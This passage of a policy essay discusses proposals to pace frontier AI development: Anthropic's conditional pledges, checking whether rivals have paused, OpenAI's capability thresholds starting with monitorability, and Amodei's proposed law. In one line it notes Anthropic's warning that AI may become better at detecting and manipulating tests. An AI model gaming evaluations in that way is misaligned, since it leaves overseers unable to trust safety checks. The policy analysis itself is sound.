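The remaining promise is easier to trigger. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. For example, a rival might publish a cheap filter that blocks more requests for help with weapons. Anthropic does not promise to delay anything in the meantime, so this promise would slow it down less than the others would.

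Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these promises applies. About once a year, an outside reviewer will check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. The company can also change the policy with its board's approval, and it only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so a rival that had relied on the old version might get no warning.

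Mowshowitz has similar doubts about a promise in Amodei's November essay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop, whatever its rivals were doing, if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find this out, or why it would then stop. He also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law, SB 53, and kept another for its real decisions. Anthropic says openly in its policy that it handles some legal requirements in separate documents, but a developer could use the same arrangement to treat a legally required report as a formality.

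### A pledge to slow down if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic went further. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI's growing role in AI research, the company said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is weaker than a promise, but the condition removes much of the danger of stopping alone.

Carlsmith's example shows how, with its risks of 50% if you win the race, 60% if your rival wins and 10% if both of you go slowly. If you stop only once you have seen your rival stop, and the chance of that is *q*, the risk is

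50% − 40% × *q*.

This is never worse than racing, however unlikely your rival is to stop.

The checks don't have to be perfect. Let *x* be the chance that a rival that seems to have stopped is secretly racing and will win. If a developer pauses, the risk is 10% + 50% × *x*, which is lower than the 50% risk from its own victory as long as *x* is below 80%. A developer that is much safer than its rival needs better evidence that the rival has stopped. If its own victory carried a risk of only 30%, *x* would have to be below 40%.

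If two developers each pledge to slow down only after the other does, both can wait forever. They could instead agree on a starting date, or make their pledges take effect once every developer on a list had signed. The longer the list, the more developers could block the pledges by not signing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and in 2025 it was still not in force, because several of them, including the United States and China, had not ratified it.

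According to Scientific American, Anthropic called for "a global coordination mechanism" but gave few specifics, citing arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 of these missiles and let each other's inspectors watch them do it. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The treaty also shows what can go wrong when an agreement leaves someone out, because American officials complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty prohibited.

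### The tools that a pledge would need

Training runs are much harder to count than missiles. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about this problem, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and institutions for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post from the AI Futures Project. The letter is not binding. Without such tools, Anthropic could not tell whether the condition in its June pledge had been met.

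Inspectors could tell from a data centre's electricity use that its chips were busy, but not whether they were training a model, because a paused developer would still be using most of its chips to serve customers. Pretraining a large model usually takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas a much smaller group can answer a customer's question, so inspectors might detect pretraining from the traffic between chips. Reinforcement learning would be harder to spot because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, as it does for customers. Small experiments on more efficient training methods would be even harder to spot. An agreement to stop pretraining may therefore be the easiest to check, although developers could get round it by putting more work into the later stages of training.

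Developers would also have to agree on what to slow. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to do it. He expects governments to attempt it anyway once rapid progress or further incidents frighten people, and fears they will choose a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

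### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI should become. Developers could relax the limits as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to measure monitorability, which is how well people can see and understand what a model is doing. This is a good place to start, because many other safeguards work only if somebody notices when a model misbehaves. The test would also make safety research a condition of further capability research, so developers would have a commercial reason to fund safety research.

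In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the plan "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot. No one enforces it yet. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan for AI laboratories to agree on the limits among themselves. Such an agreement might need government approval, since American antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to hold back their products.

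OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. According to UA.News, Pachocki has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. One likely reason is that models divide text into tokens of different lengths. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one uses tokens averaging four characters and the other uses tokens averaging five. If the first model's perplexity is 10, the second's is about 18, because it predicts more text at each step. Developers could solve this by measuring prediction error per character. They would also need test passages that none of their models had seen in training.

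A harder problem to fix is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without improving its pretrained base at predicting text. DeepSeek showed this with R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. A threshold based on the pretrained model's perplexity would have missed the entire improvement.

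Perplexity also doesn't measure how smart a model is relative to people. In 2022 Redwood Research found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. By that measure, AI passed the human level while it was still far behind people at most useful work. A limit defined relative to people must therefore depend on OpenAI's unspecified "other evaluations".

### Amodei's proposed law

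Amodei had published his proposals for legislation a few hours earlier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his plan would require frontier companies to assess a model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Smaller companies would be exempt. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A regulator could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

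In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on capability research. He now prefers capability thresholds, which a developer could pass only if its safety and security had improved to match. Parekh points out that these thresholds and the power to block training together come close to requiring a licence to train, and considers this the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

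A threshold of this kind rewards a developer for making its models safer. It also avoids the main weakness of a cap on computation, because an efficient follower that reached the same capability with fewer chips would face the same threshold. But Amodei leaves the levels for a qualified agency to set, and the agency would have trouble applying them. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it is trained, so the agency would have to rely on forecasts or test versions saved partway through training. Anthropic's own policy also warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

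Amodei would also require every frontier company to admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. His model is bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the banks they oversee. Bank examiners have legal powers that evaluators invited by a company lack, but those powers do little good unless examiners use them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023. Mowshowitz has the same worry about mandatory testing, since the leading companies already test their models and a test only matters if failing it has consequences. With the power to block training, the agency could impose a consequence, if it were prepared to use that power against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

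The law would also impose a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day rule on every frontier company, starting at 60 to 90 days. By the same arithmetic as before, a developer that waited 90 days would lose 45 days of progress per generation if the new model doubled its researchers' speed, or 15 days if the model made them only 20% faster.

A developer could still release the model during the wait. Researchers at a foreign company could then buy access through a reseller and use it for their own work, while the developer's capability researchers still could not use it. Lawmakers could prevent this by delaying the release for the same period. ChinaTalk's reasoning about release delays suggests that this would also help preserve the American lead.

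Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions. Liability gives a developer some reason to be careful about risks that regulators have missed, although a catastrophe could be so severe that no court is left to award damages.

Some critics consider the plan too weak. Democratic Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would restrict American companies more than a waiting period would, but lawmakers would still have to define superintelligence and find a way to detect it.

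Neither law is likely to pass soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh says Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but it would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also portrays politics as very slow to respond to AI. State laws may come sooner, and Amodei intends his principles for states and other countries too.

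### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

A company that helps write its industry's rules can write them to suit itself. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people in order to do this. The leak in October 2026 of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress gave critics another reason to object. One of the company's senior lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws, according to UA.News.

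In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting him decide the pace. When Karpf wrote in September, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, preparing to list on the stock market and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if Amodei is sincere, those are good reasons not to let his company police itself. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection by having a public agency set the thresholds.

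The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that Anthropic is capturing its regulators. According to UA.News, he thinks companies usually capture regulators slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are largely wary of the industry.

The details of Amodei's plan support both sides. He would exempt small companies, which a leader trying to shut out newcomers would be unlikely to want, and his legal waiting period is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. But the first developer to pass a safety threshold might have months to sell a model that no rival could yet match. His proposals for stricter measures against distillation would also protect Anthropic from competitors that copy its models. These measures may well be good for safety too, but they deserve the most suspicion because Anthropic would have reason to want them even if AI were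 harmless.

### The fear of losing ground to China

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. Amodei replies that tighter export controls would preserve the American lead and let companies be more careful. He wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres.

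The American lead is about seven months. If a 90-day waiting period delayed American developers by 45 days per generation and did not delay Chinese developers, the lead would last roughly four to five generations. At 15 days per generation, it would last about 14. Amodei's export controls might extend the lead, but they could also make China less willing to join the international safety effort that he wants the United States to pursue at the same time.

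American restraint would probably slow Chinese developers too. ChinaTalk concluded that they depend on American advances for much of their speed. Lifland and colleagues use the same argument to support American rules that don't wait for an agreement with China. They argue that if American companies had less capable models and worse algorithms, Chinese companies would have less to distil or steal. *AI 2040*, an earlier plan from the AI Futures Project, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but Lifland and colleagues now think it may be good to start with domestic regulation and expand from there. Mowshowitz also thinks that the United States could manage the risk from China, and that its lead is larger than Amodei believes.

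Häggström goes further and wants companies to stop without waiting for a law. He criticises Amodei for recommending a wait of 60 to 90 days but adopting one of only 14 days until competitors are bound as well. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. People call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against it. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have criticised his argument.

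A country is better placed than a company to slow down alone. China trails the United States by about seven months and has far fewer chips, whereas Anthropic's closest American rivals may be only two or three months behind it and can buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of researchers. If Anthropic alone adopted a 90-day wait and lost 45 days per generation, a three-month lead could disappear in two generations. A law that imposed the same wait on Anthropic and these rivals would leave their order unchanged.
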